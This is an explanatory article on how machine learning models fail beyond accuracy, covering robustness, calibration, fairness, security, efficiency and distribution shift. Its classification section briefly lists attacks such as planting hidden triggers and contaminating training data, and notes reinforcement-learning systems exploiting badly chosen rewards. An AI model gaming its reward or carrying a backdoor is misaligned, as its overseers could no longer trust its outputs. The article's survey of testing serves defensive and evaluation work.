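# Machine learning failures beyond accuracy: types, causes and tests

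## What accuracy measures and what it leaves out

In machine learning, a program derives its rule from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The resulting model takes an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, and returns a prediction. Developers mostly judge a model by its accuracy, the share of test cases it answers correctly. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recounts how scores on shared test sets have also become the main way researchers compare methods.

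A model can have high accuracy and still fail in use. Its performance may drop when its inputs change, its stated probabilities may be wrong, its errors may fall mostly on one group of people, an attacker may manipulate it, or it may run too slowly or cost too much. Accuracy does not reveal these failures because of how developers compute it.

### Training and the held-out test

In supervised learning, the most widely used form of machine learning, developers start with past cases for which they have the right answer, called the label. For a lender, a case is one application (income, debts, payment history) and the label records whether the borrower later defaulted. The model contains adjustable numbers called parameters. Training software compares the model's predictions with the labels, shifts the parameters a little to reduce the mismatch, and repeats this many times.

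A model's performance on its training data is a poor guide to its performance on new cases, because a flexible model can memorise the training data. According to Raschka's lecture slides, *Model Evaluation 2*, error on the training data is an optimistic estimate of error on new cases, while error on a separate test set is an unbiased estimate if the model and the test sample are chosen independently. Developers therefore split their data. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, describes three parts: training data to fit the model, validation data to tune its settings, and test data, also called the held-out test set, to check the result.

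What the developers want is the probability that the model's answer h(x) matches the true answer c(x) for a future case x. They have no future cases, so they compute the share of correct answers on n test cases instead:

accuracy = (number of test cases with h(x) = c(x)) / n

This share is a good estimate of the probability only if future cases come from the same source as the test cases. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) likens it to a contract about the model's aggregate performance on future data from that source. The contract does not cover other sources or any single case.

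A model can easily come to depend on its test set without anyone cheating. Hardt (2015) describes how this happens in public competitions in *The reusable holdout*, a post for Google. A team submits a model, sees its score on the held-out data and adjusts the model in response. The model then depends on the held-out data, and its score can keep rising while its performance on new cases does not. Test questions can also leak into training data. To prevent this, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) withholds test data from developers in an evaluation programme it announced in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

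Even a clean test set is only a sample, and another sample would give a slightly different score. Each case contributes a 1 if the model is right and a 0 if it is wrong. If the true accuracy is p, one such result has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), and the average of n independent results has

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

About 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, which here means accuracy across the wider population of cases that resemble the test set. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its guidance on AI evaluation, distinguishes this from accuracy on the fixed test items. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score is too wide for accuracy on those items.

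In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) read 200 papers from leading conferences on language processing and computer vision and found that most gave single figures without error bars. The omission matters when rival methods differ by a point or less. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) cites an estimate that in 86% of medical imaging classification papers, the claim to outperform a rival method had a more than 5% probability of being false.

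### A loan-default model

In a hypothetical example, a lender has a model that flags applicants it predicts will default. The lender tests it on 10,000 past applicants whose outcomes are known, 8,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B. A flagged applicant who defaulted is a true positive, and one who repaid is a false positive. An unflagged applicant who defaulted is a false negative, and one who repaid is a true negative.

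| | Applicants | Defaulted | True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8,000 | 640 | 384 | 256 | 256 | 7,104 |
| Group B | 2,000 | 360 | 216 | 144 | 144 | 1,496 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 400 | 8,600 |

The model classifies 600 + 8,600 = 9,200 of the 10,000 applicants correctly, an accuracy of 92%. The standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 10,000), or 0.27 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about plus or minus 0.5 points.

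The model's 92% accuracy looks less impressive beside a rule that predicts "no default" for everyone. Only 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants defaulted, a base rate of 10%, so the rule is 90% accurate. The model corrects 600 of the rule's errors and adds 400 of its own, a net gain of 200 cases. The margin of error is about 62, so the two-point advantage is not noise. But a reader couldn't tell from the two accuracy figures that the model catches 600 defaulters and the rule catches none.

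Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool named RisCanvi since 2009 to assess the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) tested it on 1,881 releases from 2019, 29% of which ended in reoffending. RisCanvi was 71.5% accurate, but it missed 84.3% of the reoffenders. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been about 71% accurate. Singh and Castillo also trained a simple points-based model that missed only 17% of the reoffenders. Its accuracy was lower, at 64.6%, because it wrongly flagged 43% of the people who did not reoffend. Which tool is preferable depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, and accuracy does not measure that.

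Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) object to this equal weighting on several grounds in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*. Mistaking a person for an animal is a more serious error than mistaking a cat for a dog. Missing a stop sign matters more when pedestrians are near it. Rare cases barely affect an average, so a system with 99% accuracy may have severe faults in the remaining 1% of cases. For the lender, a false negative can mean losing most of a loan, while a false positive means lost interest and an applicant turned away for no good reason, yet accuracy counts each as one error in 10,000.

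European law uses "accuracy" more broadly. When the European Commission requested technical standards for the EU's AI Act, it defined accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for. It warned against confusing this with "statistical accuracy", the share of correct answers (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026, *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*).

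On the lender's task in that broader sense, the 92% leaves at least five questions open:

- Robustness: would the model still score 92% after a recession, or after a change in how applicants report their income?
- Calibration: of the applicants to whom the model assigns a 20% chance of default, do about 20% default?
- Fairness: do the 800 errors fall more heavily on group A or on group B, and are they the same kind of error in both?
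- Security: could an applicant, or someone with access to the training data, manipulate the model into approving a bad loan?
- Efficiency: can the lender get each answer quickly and cheaply enough to use it?

### The test oracle problem

To count errors, a tester needs a way to tell whether an output is correct, which software engineers call a test oracle. This is easy for a payroll program, because the tester can work out the right salary by hand and compare it with the output. Zhang and colleagues describe oracles as particularly hard to find in machine learning, because people build models to answer questions whose answers they do not yet have. The lender, for example, needs a model because it cannot look up who will default.

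A wrong prediction does not crash the software or produce an error message. Suppose the model gives an applicant a 7% chance of default, the lender grants the loan and the borrower defaults. The software combined the inputs with its parameters and returned a number between 0 and 1, as its programmers intended. The default does not prove that the model was wrong, since about 7 in every 100 such borrowers should default if the estimate is right. Ordinary programming mistakes can also go unnoticed. If the training code reads monthly income as annual income, the model will probably still run but be somewhat worse. Zhang and colleagues note that a low score may come from a fault in the data, the learning program or the software library beneath it, and that the score alone is not enough to locate the fault.

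A held-out test compares predictions with labels, but labels arrive late and are sometimes wrong. In Catalonia the label depends on whether a person reoffends within five years, so the outcomes for the 2019 releases were complete only in 2024. A return to prison does not always mean that someone reoffended after release, because courts are slow and some people go back for a crime they committed before their first sentence. Singh and Castillo had to turn the legal rules into a labelling program and correct it repeatedly against the judgement of specialists. The lender also never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Metamorphic tests are one partial substitute for labels. They check how an output changes when the tester alters the input in a known way.

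### Underspecification

Even when the labels are right and the test set is large, two models can have the same accuracy and behave differently in use. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it can return many models with equally strong held-out performance.

"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" illustrates the problem with a simple model of an epidemic. In the early weeks, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average time a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this difference but not β or D separately. Many pairs of values therefore fit the data equally well, but their forecasts of the peak differ by orders of magnitude. A neural network has far more parameters, and its training data leave far more of them undetermined.

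In the best-known of their experiments, from 2020, the team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, then a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies used identical code and data and differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the network's starting parameters and other chance elements of training. On ordinary test images the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's ordinary score did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated images, so picking the copy with the best ordinary score would not have helped. Pixelation was the most extreme case, and when the team altered the images' brightness instead, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

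Later work has mostly supported the finding while narrowing it. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and separated real differences in quality from chance differences due to the finite test set. On images from the same source as the training data, true accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of only 0.034 points. On sketches of the same kinds of object, the standard deviation was 0.257 points, still well below the 2.4 points for pixelation. Jordan also derived a rule for tasks with two classes: retraining a typical network changes its test score by a standard deviation of about √(error rate / 2n), even when its quality stays the same. If the loan model were such a network, a new seed would shift its 92% accuracy by about 0.2 points.

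The effect also depends on the kind of model and on what the tester measures. The lender's data form a table, and *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) found minimal variation between seeds across five models and three tabular datasets, even on shifted data. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared language models trained from ten seeds at each of five sizes and found them largely stable, with some exceptions. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), Le and Cao trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits. The networks' accuracies varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. Le and Cao then tried to prove, for 100 images per network, that no alteration below a certain size could change the network's answer. The share of images for which they succeeded had a standard deviation of up to 28.9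 percentage points, which is hard to attribute to chance even with only ten networks.

Models with similar average accuracy can also disagree about individuals. Singh and Castillo compared 78 reoffending models of similar accuracy and fairness, whose internal weights differed considerably. Two models picked at random agreed about a given person 91% of the time, much more often than in the theoretical worst case. For roughly 30% of people, at least one model gave a different prediction from the others, mostly in cases close to the decision threshold. Frohnapfel and colleagues found that retraining on resampled data exposes more of these conflicts than varying only a model's settings and seed. However, they counted models up to ten points less accurate than the best as comparable, which is generous. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) relays the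 argument that US credit law requires lenders to justify refusals, and that a refusal is harder to justify if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan.

### Where the test sits in MLOps

A held-out test is one step in building and running a machine learning system. A team collects and labels data, trains a model, tests it offline, deploys it, monitors it in use and retrains it when necessary. The practices and tools for this work are called MLOps, short for machine learning operations.

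Teams measure held-out accuracy offline, on historical data. Zhang and colleagues give several reasons to keep testing online, after deployment, including that test data usually don't fully represent future data and that an offline test cannot reveal live problems such as lost data or delayed calls. One online method is the A/B test, which divides users between the old model and the new one and compares the results. A shop that only has to count clicks can run one in days, but the lender would have to wait for borrowers to repay or default.

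## How machine learning failures are classified

Published classifications of machine learning failures differ mainly in which question they were designed to answer. Suppose the lender changes its application form to ask for income before tax instead of after tax. Applicants now report higher incomes, and the model begins to approve bad loans. A security officer would ask whether anyone did this on purpose, a tester would ask which measurement should have caught it, and an engineer would ask which step of the process went wrong.

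### Intent and tested property

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, by Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard University (2019), sorts failures by intent. An attacker causes an intentional failure, while an unintentional failure occurs when the system, without an attacker, produces a result that is "formally correct but completely unsafe". The paper is written for lawyers and policymakers as well as engineers.

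They list 11 intentional failures, which fall into roughly three groups:

- Attacks on what the model does: altering an input, altering a physical object that the model will see, contaminating the training data, and repurposing the model for a different task.
- Attacks that extract information: recovering private features, working out whether a person's record was in the training data, copying the model, and recovering the training data as a dishonest provider.
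- Attacks through suppliers: tampering with a model that others download, planting a hidden trigger while training a model for a client, and exploiting bugs in the software beneath the model.

The 11 attacks are classified by what they compromise, how much the attacker must know, and whether the attacker breaks any access rule. In seven of them, the attacker breaks none. For example, researchers copied a credit-risk model on the commercial service BigML in 10 minutes, using 1,150 ordinary queries. Conventional computer security relies heavily on keeping unauthorised people out, which gives little protection to a lender that lets the public send inputs to its model.

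Two of the six unintentional failures concern reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The system may exploit a badly chosen reward, or do damage while pursuing its goal. The other four are a change of environment, ordinary inputs that happen to fool the model, common corruptions such as noise or tilted images, and incomplete testing.

Neither list has an entry for unfairness or miscalibration. If the loan model turns away more creditworthy applicants from one group than from the other, the failure involves no attacker, and none of the six accidents describes it. The closest is "incomplete testing", which means that developers did not test under realistic conditions, but a model can be unfair even under those conditions.

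Testers tend to start from what they can measure. The survey by Zhang and colleagues sorts research by the property under test: correctness, model relevance (whether the learning method is more complex than the data justify), robustness, security, data privacy, efficiency, fairness and interpretability. Correctness is what held-out accuracy estimates, and their measure of robustness is the difference between two values of it,

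r = E(S) − E(S′)

where E(S) is the correctness of the system and E(S′) is its correctness after someone or something disturbs its data, learning program or software library. They concede that the properties are not strictly independent, because they can share root causes, but treat them separately because they show up in different ways.

Of the papers Zhang and colleagues surveyed, 38.7% tested correctness, 26.8% robustness or security, and 12.0% fairness. Efficiency and privacy had fewer than six papers each. These figures describe research in 2019 and are weak evidence of how often each failure occurs in practice. The survey excluded papers on traditional validation measures such as precision, so it understates how much everyday testing is about correctness. Zhang and colleagues also searched for papers using the names of the properties on their own list, which didn't include calibration,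 so its absence from the results doesn't show that nobody was testing it.

### Conditions of use and place in the system

*A Guide to Failure in Machine Learning* (Heim, Wright and Shriver, 2025) attributes failure either to a lack of reliability or to a lack of robustness, and connects both to established engineering concepts.

In software engineering, reliability is the probability that software runs without failure for a given period in a given environment. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) stresses that this probability depends on the operational profile, meaning how often each kind of input occurs in use. The loan model shows why. It is right about 93.6% of applicants in group A and 85.6% in group B, and the test set's mix of four to one gives the overall 92%. If half of future applicants came from each group, the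 expected accuracy would be

0.5 × 93.6% + 0.5 × 85.6% = 89.6%

even though the model handled each group exactly as well as before.

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's framework for managing AI risks, adopts an international definition of robustness as the ability to maintain performance under a variety of circumstances. NIST includes unanticipated uses among these circumstances.

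The trouble is that the boundary between the two moves with the specification. If the lender's requirements mention recessions, a model that fails in one is unreliable. If they don't, it lacks robustness. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) borrows a view from aviation, where engineers treat fragile software as evidence of inadequate requirements. On this view, developers should include abnormal and extreme inputs in the specified range from the start. The model's total error over that range would then be the sum of two parts,

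total error = error from lack of robustness + remaining error

where the remainder comes from poor generalisation to new but normal inputs. The paper offers this as a direction for future work and doesn't measure either part.

The two-way split helps a team decide whether the fault lies in the model or the specification, but it is too coarse for choosing a test. A model with bad probabilities and a model that answers too slowly can both fail under expected conditions, so both would presumably count as unreliable. The lender can detect slow answers by timing the model, but needs years of repayment records to detect bad probabilities.

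Engineers who have to repair a system often sort failures by where in development they arise. *The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) divides development into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback, and lists what can go wrong at each. It uses failure mode and effects analysis, a standard method in car manufacturing. A team rates each possible failure for severity, frequency and detection, then multiplies the three ratings to set priorities. The same effect can have causes at several steps. A model may learn from outdated information because someone requested the data late, because collection took too long, or because the data sat waiting to enter the database. These causes have the same result in the finished model, but different people have to fix them.

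Some recent classifications also cover the software around a model. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) sorts 15 failures of applications built on large language models (LLMs) by whether they arise before, during or after the model generates its answer. For example, calibration problems arise during generation, and compromises between quality and cost or speed arise afterwards. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) covers agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks, and divides robustness by what changes around them. A tool may stop responding, a database may return its columns in a new order, or a user may word the same request differently.

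### Standards and official frameworks

ISO/IEC 25059 is a quality standard for AI systems from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. The draft second edition, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), lists nine main characteristics of an AI product, including security and performance efficiency, which it extends to include environmental sustainability. It places robustness under reliability. arc42's short reference page, *ISO/IEC 25059*, indicates that the new edition has reached the final draft stage.

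Fairness appears in a note on "societal and ethical risk mitigation", in a long list that also includes privacy and labour practices, rather than in the product table. Robustness means maintaining correct results "under any circumstances". No team can test every circumstance, so someone still has to decide which ones matter.

NIST's framework, which is under revision, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and leaves out efficiency. Security and fairness each have an entry, and robustness comes under validity and reliability. The other four are safety, accountability with transparency, explainability, and privacy protection. Several of these go beyond robustness, calibration, fairness, security and efficiency. But accountability and transparency depend partly on how an organisation behaves, and a tester can't establish them by running the model on more cases.

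| | Robustness | Calibration | Fairness | Security | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CEN | Yes | No | In a note only | Yes | Yes |
| NIST | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the four has an entry for calibration, although it is one of the seven metrics in HELM, Stanford University's benchmark for language models. An entry for correctness does not cover calibration if correctness is measured by accuracy, which depends only on which side of a cut-off each probability falls. The loan model would still be 92% accurate if it replaced every probability above the cut-off with 99% and every one below it with 1%, but a lender that set interest rates from those numbers would lose money.

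### Five kinds of failure

A classification meant for testing should separate failures that need different tests. Grouping failures into robustness, calibration, fairness, security and efficiency does this reasonably well, because each type occurs when a different assumption is false.

| Kind | Assumption that fails | Who or what chooses the bad input | Quantities compared | Test oracle | Labels needed? |
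|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Inputs in use resemble those in the test | Circumstances, such as a recession or a new form | Performance on original and changed inputs | True labels, or a rule for how the output should respond to the change | Yes for accuracy, no for metamorphic tests |
| Calibration | Of the cases given a 20% probability, about 20% come true | Nobody: ordinary inputs are enough | Stated probability and observed frequency | Recorded outcomes for many predictions | Yes |
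| Fairness | Average performance describes every group | Nobody: ordinary inputs are enough | Decisions or errors across groups, or across similar individuals | A chosen fairness metric and an acceptable gap | Yes for error rates, no for approval rates |
| Security | Nobody is trying to make the model fail or reveal something | An attacker | Results with and without an attack | The attacker's goal, as the threat model states it | Depends on the goal |
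| Efficiency | Each answer arrives in time and within budget | Usually nobody: heavy traffic or long inputs are enough | Time, memory, energy or money used, and the limit | The limit itself | No |

Whether a test needs labels largely determines when the lender can run it. The lender can time the model or compare approval rates between groups now, but it must wait for labels before checking the probabilities the model gave this year's applicants.

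### Cases on the border

Some failures fit two kinds equally well if one looks only at the symptom. Their cause determines which test is valid.

A tiny change of input can flip a prediction. For example, a model may stop flagging an application when the applicant reports a monthly income of €2,010 instead of €2,000. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) calls resistance to such changes robustness, which is non-adversarial when the changes are accidental and adversarial when they are deliberate. If the new figure comes from a rounding rule in the lender's software, the useful test is to apply the rounding to many applications and measure how far performance falls on average, which is the difference r above.

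If the applicant chose the figure to get past the model, an average is misleading. Zhang and colleagues define resistance to attack at a given input x with a stricter condition:

h(x′) = h(x) for every x′ within distance δ of x

A single exception is enough to break it. Suppose that one in every 1,000 small changes to a refused application would get it approved. A test with random changes finds a flip rate of 0.1%, which sounds harmless. An applicant who can try 1,000 independent random changes on an online quotation page has a chance of success of

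1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

and one who searches intelligently may need far fewer attempts.

The strict condition is a poor guide to accidents, though, because it gives a change that almost never happens the same weight as one that happens daily. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an argument that a stop sign knocked down by the wind is a more realistic danger than an attacker who subtly alters one. A flip is also not always a fault. Any model with a cut-off has applicants just on either side of it, so a small real difference in income may properly change the decision.

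The second case is a model whose probabilities are wrong for one group. Suppose a model gives 1,000 applicants a 20% chance of default:

| | Applicants | Stated probability | Defaulted | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 20% | 128 | 16% |
| Group B | 200 | 20% | 72 | 36% |
| All | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 20% |

The model passes an ordinary calibration test because 20% of all applicants defaulted, as predicted. Testing each group separately shows that the model overstates the risk for A by 4 percentage points and understates it for B by 16. This test measures calibration, since it compares probabilities with outcomes, but it relies on a division into groups that comes from fairness testing.

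The remedy again depends on the cause. If a model's probabilities were too low for everyone, the lender could correct them with one adjustment. Here, any single replacement for 20% that is more accurate for one group is less accurate for the other. The model may lack information that distinguishes the groups, or its training data may have included too few people from B. Whether the gap is also unfair is a separate judgement. Members of A may pay more interest than their risk warrants, while members of B may receive loans that many of them can't repay. The calibration figures don't show which harm is worse.

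The third case is an input built to waste computation, such as a request that makes a language model produce an enormously long answer. It looks like an efficiency failure because it slows the service and raises the bill, but the usual efficiency test can miss it. That test replays ordinary traffic and reports the tail latency, often the time within which 99% of requests finish. Suppose 995 of 1,000 requests take 0.1 seconds of computing each and an attacker's five take 60 seconds each. The 99th percentile is still 0.1 seconds, even though the attacker's requests use 300 of the 399.5 seconds of computing, or about 75%.

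If the attacker arrived this month, replaying last month's traffic wouldn't include those five requests. A security test would search for the most computationally demanding request that the service accepts, and the likely fix is to limit computation per request. If ordinary users were causing the slowdown, such a limit might cut off legitimate work, and the operator would do better to buy more hardware or use a smaller model. Siva Kumar and colleagues list availability among the things that attackers can compromise, but none of their 11 attacks exactly matches this one.

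Even when no one is attacking a system, operators can choose the wrong repair if they go by the symptom alone. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a classification of failures in the infrastructure that runs language models, gives the example of error 429, which a server returns when it rejects excess requests. Client programs may all be retrying at the same moment, in which case they should wait a random interval before each retry. Or the server may have failed to release the slots that finished requests were using, which changing the clients' timing won't fix. *FailureAtlas* therefore sorts failures by the layer in which they arise and by how easily operators can detect them.

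### Failures outside the five kinds

A model can pass tests of all five kinds and still make decisions that nobody can explain. Zhang and colleagues define interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision, and note that it is still hard to define mathematically. A lender that must give a refused applicant a reason can't get one by measuring the model's errors more carefully.

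Privacy fits only partly. An attacker who extracts someone's record from a model causes a security failure. Differential privacy, the most popular formal definition, instead concerns the training procedure. It requires that for any two training sets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record, and any set of possible results R,

Pr[training on D₁ gives a result in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D₂ gives a result in R]

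Under differential privacy with ε = 0.1, including one person's record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. A tester can't establish this guarantee by trying a few attacks and failing, because it must hold for every possible result and every pair of training sets that differ by one person's record.

Wrongly specified objectives are probably the most serious omission. Siva Kumar and colleagues repeat a well-known example in which a cleaning robot knocks over a vase in its path because it is rewarded only for moving a box across a room. The example comes from reinforcement learning, which only one of the 144 papers in Zhang and colleagues' survey tested, but the problem also affects simple prediction. The lender's label treats a borrower who missed the last payment the same as one who never paid anything. A model could predict that label accurately, with sound probabilities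 and equal error rates, and still turn away profitable customers. Comparing its predictions with the labels would not reveal the mistake, which is in the choice of label.

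## Robustness: natural changes in the input

Robustness is how well a model keeps its performance when its inputs change for reasons other than an attack. The most important changes are distribution shifts, which are differences between the data used to build and test the model and the data it receives in use.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Write P(x, y) for the probability that a case has inputs x and label y. This joint probability splits into factors in two ways:

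P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

Here P(y | x) is the probability of label y among cases with inputs x, and P(x | y) is the probability of inputs x among cases with label y. Each kind of shift changes a different factor:

- Input shift (covariate shift): P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. The lender gets more young applicants, but a young applicant with a given record is as risky as before.
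- Base-rate shift (label shift): P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not. More people default, but the new defaulters resemble the old ones in income and debt.
- Concept shift: P(y | x) changes. The same record now implies a different risk, perhaps because interest rates have risen.

Under an input shift, the model is right about each kind of applicant as often as before, and only the numbers of each kind change. Developers can therefore estimate the new accuracy from the old test set by giving each old case the weight

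w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

and averaging. This fails for applicants of a kind that never appeared in the old data, because there is nothing to reweight.

A base-rate shift alters individual risks too. By Bayes' rule, an applicant's odds of default are

P(default | x) / P(repay | x) = [P(x | default) / P(x | repay)] × [P(default) / P(repay)]

A base-rate shift doesn't change the first bracket. If the base rate rises from 10% to 20%, the second bracket goes from 1/9 to 1/4, which multiplies everyone's odds by 2.25. An applicant who had a 20% chance of default now has a 36% chance. A model that still predicts 20% is no longer calibrated, even if it ranks applicants as well as before.

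Real events tend to involve all three. A recession changes who applies for loans, how many borrowers default and how likely a borrower with a given income is to default.

### The loan model in a new region

Suppose the lender expands into a new region and, to learn every outcome, lends to 1,000 applicants there regardless of what the model predicts. Of these borrowers, 20% default. The model's predictions are correct for 84% of the 1,000 borrowers, plus or minus 2.3 points, compared with 92% in the original test.

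Part of the drop is arithmetic. If π is the base rate, then

accuracy = π × true positive rate + (1 − π) × (1 − false positive rate)

In the original test the model flagged 60% of defaulters and 4.44% of those who repaid. Both rates depend only on P(x | y), so a pure base-rate shift would leave them as they were. The expected accuracy in the new region would then be

0.20 × 60% + 0.80 × 95.56% = 88.4%

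The higher base rate accounts for 3.6 of the eight lost points. The other 4.4 exceed the margin of error and need another cause.

A rule that predicts "no default" for everyone scores 90% on the original data and 80% in the new region. The model's lead over this rule grew from two points to four, but it would have grown to 8.4 points if the model's error rates for defaulters and for non-defaulters had stayed the same.

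The lender can narrow down the cause by sorting the 160 errors into missed defaulters and false positives. If the model still catches 60% of the 200 defaulters, it misses 80, and the other 80 errors are false positives, or 10% of the 800 who repaid. If instead the false positive rate is still 4.4%, the model has wrongly flagged about 36 people and missed about 124 defaulters, so it catches only 38% of the defaulters.

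A rise in false positives could come from the mix of applicants. In the original test, the false positive rate was 3.5% for group A and 8.8% for group B. If everyone in the new region belonged to group B, the expected accuracy would be 0.20 × 60% + 0.80 × 91.2% = 85.0%, which is within the margin of error of 84%. The lender can check this by counting the applicants from each group. If the mix is the usual one, the lender can compare how often borrowers with similar records default in the two regions. A difference would suggest a concept shift, although 200 defaulters are too few for a detailed comparison.

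### Learned shortcuts

Some models are fragile because they have learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Suppose that in the original region mostly people in financial trouble use prepaid phones. The model learns to treat a prepaid number as a warning sign because doing so reduces its training errors. The held-out test data contain the same coincidence, so the shortcut also improves the model's test score. If nearly everyone in the new region has a prepaid phone, the model will flag many people who would have repaid.

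Shortcuts are closely related to underspecification. If income history and phone type predict default about equally well in the training data, the data do not determine which one the model will use.

Some models that detect abusive comments learn to associate toxicity with the mere mention of certain groups of people, because the two often occur together in the training data. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, trained a standard model on part of a collection of 448,000 online comments and tested it on another part, with separate scores for comments mentioning each of eight identities, such as Muslim, Black or female. The model was 92.2% accurate overall, but only 56.0% accurate for the worst combination of identity and label.

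### Retesting on data from new sources

The most direct test of robustness is to collect new labelled data and measure accuracy again. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could, which should have favoured the models. They collected photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, and paid online workers to confirm the labels under nearly the same instructions.

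Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, which cancelled about five years of progress in the field. To find the cause, the team split the rise in error. If S and S′ are the old and new test sets, D and D′ the sources from which they come, and L the error rate, then

L(S′) − L(S) = [L(D) − L(S)] + [L(D′) − L(D)] + [L(S′) − L(D′)]

The first bracket measures how far researchers had tuned their models to the old test set, the second the difference between the sources, and the third sampling error. With 10,000 new images, sampling error explains at most about one point. Tuning to the test set should have hurt the newest models most, since their developers had the most earlier scores to learn from. Instead, the models kept nearly the same order, and the new accuracy closely followed a straight line:

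new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

A slope above 1 means that better models lost slightly less accuracy. Recht and colleagues concluded that the sources probably differed, but conceded that tuning might have lowered every model's accuracy by the same amount.

The new test set most likely differs from the original in how the team picked the images. For each candidate, the team recorded the share of workers who agreed that it showed the object. Accuracy fell by 11.8 points on average when they chose images with the same spread of agreement as the original set, but rose by 2.1 points when they chose the images with the most agreement. Accuracy therefore differed by about 14 points between two sets of correctly labelled photographs from the same website. The matching was also rough, because some images had only about ten votes. An image approved by all ten people may be less clear than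 its score indicates, which would make the new set harder than intended.

Koh and colleagues looked at larger changes. They assembled ten datasets in which each case belongs to a domain, such as a hospital, a country or a user, and described the training and test data as different mixtures of domains:

P_train = Σ q_train(d) × P(d) and P_test = Σ q_test(d) × P(d)

where P(d) is the distribution of cases in domain d and q(d) is that domain's share. In domain generalisation, the test domains are absent from training. In subpopulation shift, they are present but in different proportions, and the score is usually the model's performance on the worst one.

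| Task in WILDS | What changes | Score without the shift | Score with the shift | Same test cases or equally hard ones? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue images | Hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% | Not assured |
| Finding wheat heads in photographs | Country | 63.3% | 49.6% | Yes |
| Classifying land use from satellites | Later years, worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% | Yes |
| Completing program code | Code repository | 75.4% | 67.9% | Roughly |

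The last column matters because data from a new source may be harder for any model. For example, wheat grows more densely in some countries, which makes the heads harder to separate. Koh and colleagues trained a second model on a mixture that included the new countries, then tested both models on those countries. The second model scored 63.3%, which was 13.7 points higher than the first. Because both models were tested on the same countries, this gap measures the effect of the shift rather than the difficulty of the fields. The comparison needs labelled data from the new source, which teams often lack. For tumours, they compared performance at different hospitals, so some of the 22.9-point gap may reflect harder slides.

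These gaps do not show how often models fail on new data, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets on which performance dropped and left out others on which it did not, including one on recognising objects from cars in different places. They also tried three training methods designed to resist shifts, but on most datasets these did no better than ordinary training. The clearest exception was on the abusive comments, where a method that focuses on the worst-performing group raised that group's accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%.

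### Graded corruptions

Collecting new labelled data is slow, so testers often damage the data they already have. A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so its label remains valid. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applied 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet's test images, including noise, blur, snow, fog and pixelation, each at five levels of severity. The resulting benchmark, ImageNet-C, has 75 damaged versions of the test set.

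Some corruptions do more harm than others, so a plain average would mostly reflect the worst ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. For corruption c,

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [A(1, c) + … + A(5, c)]

where E(s, c) is the model's error rate at severity s and A(s, c) is AlexNet's. The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

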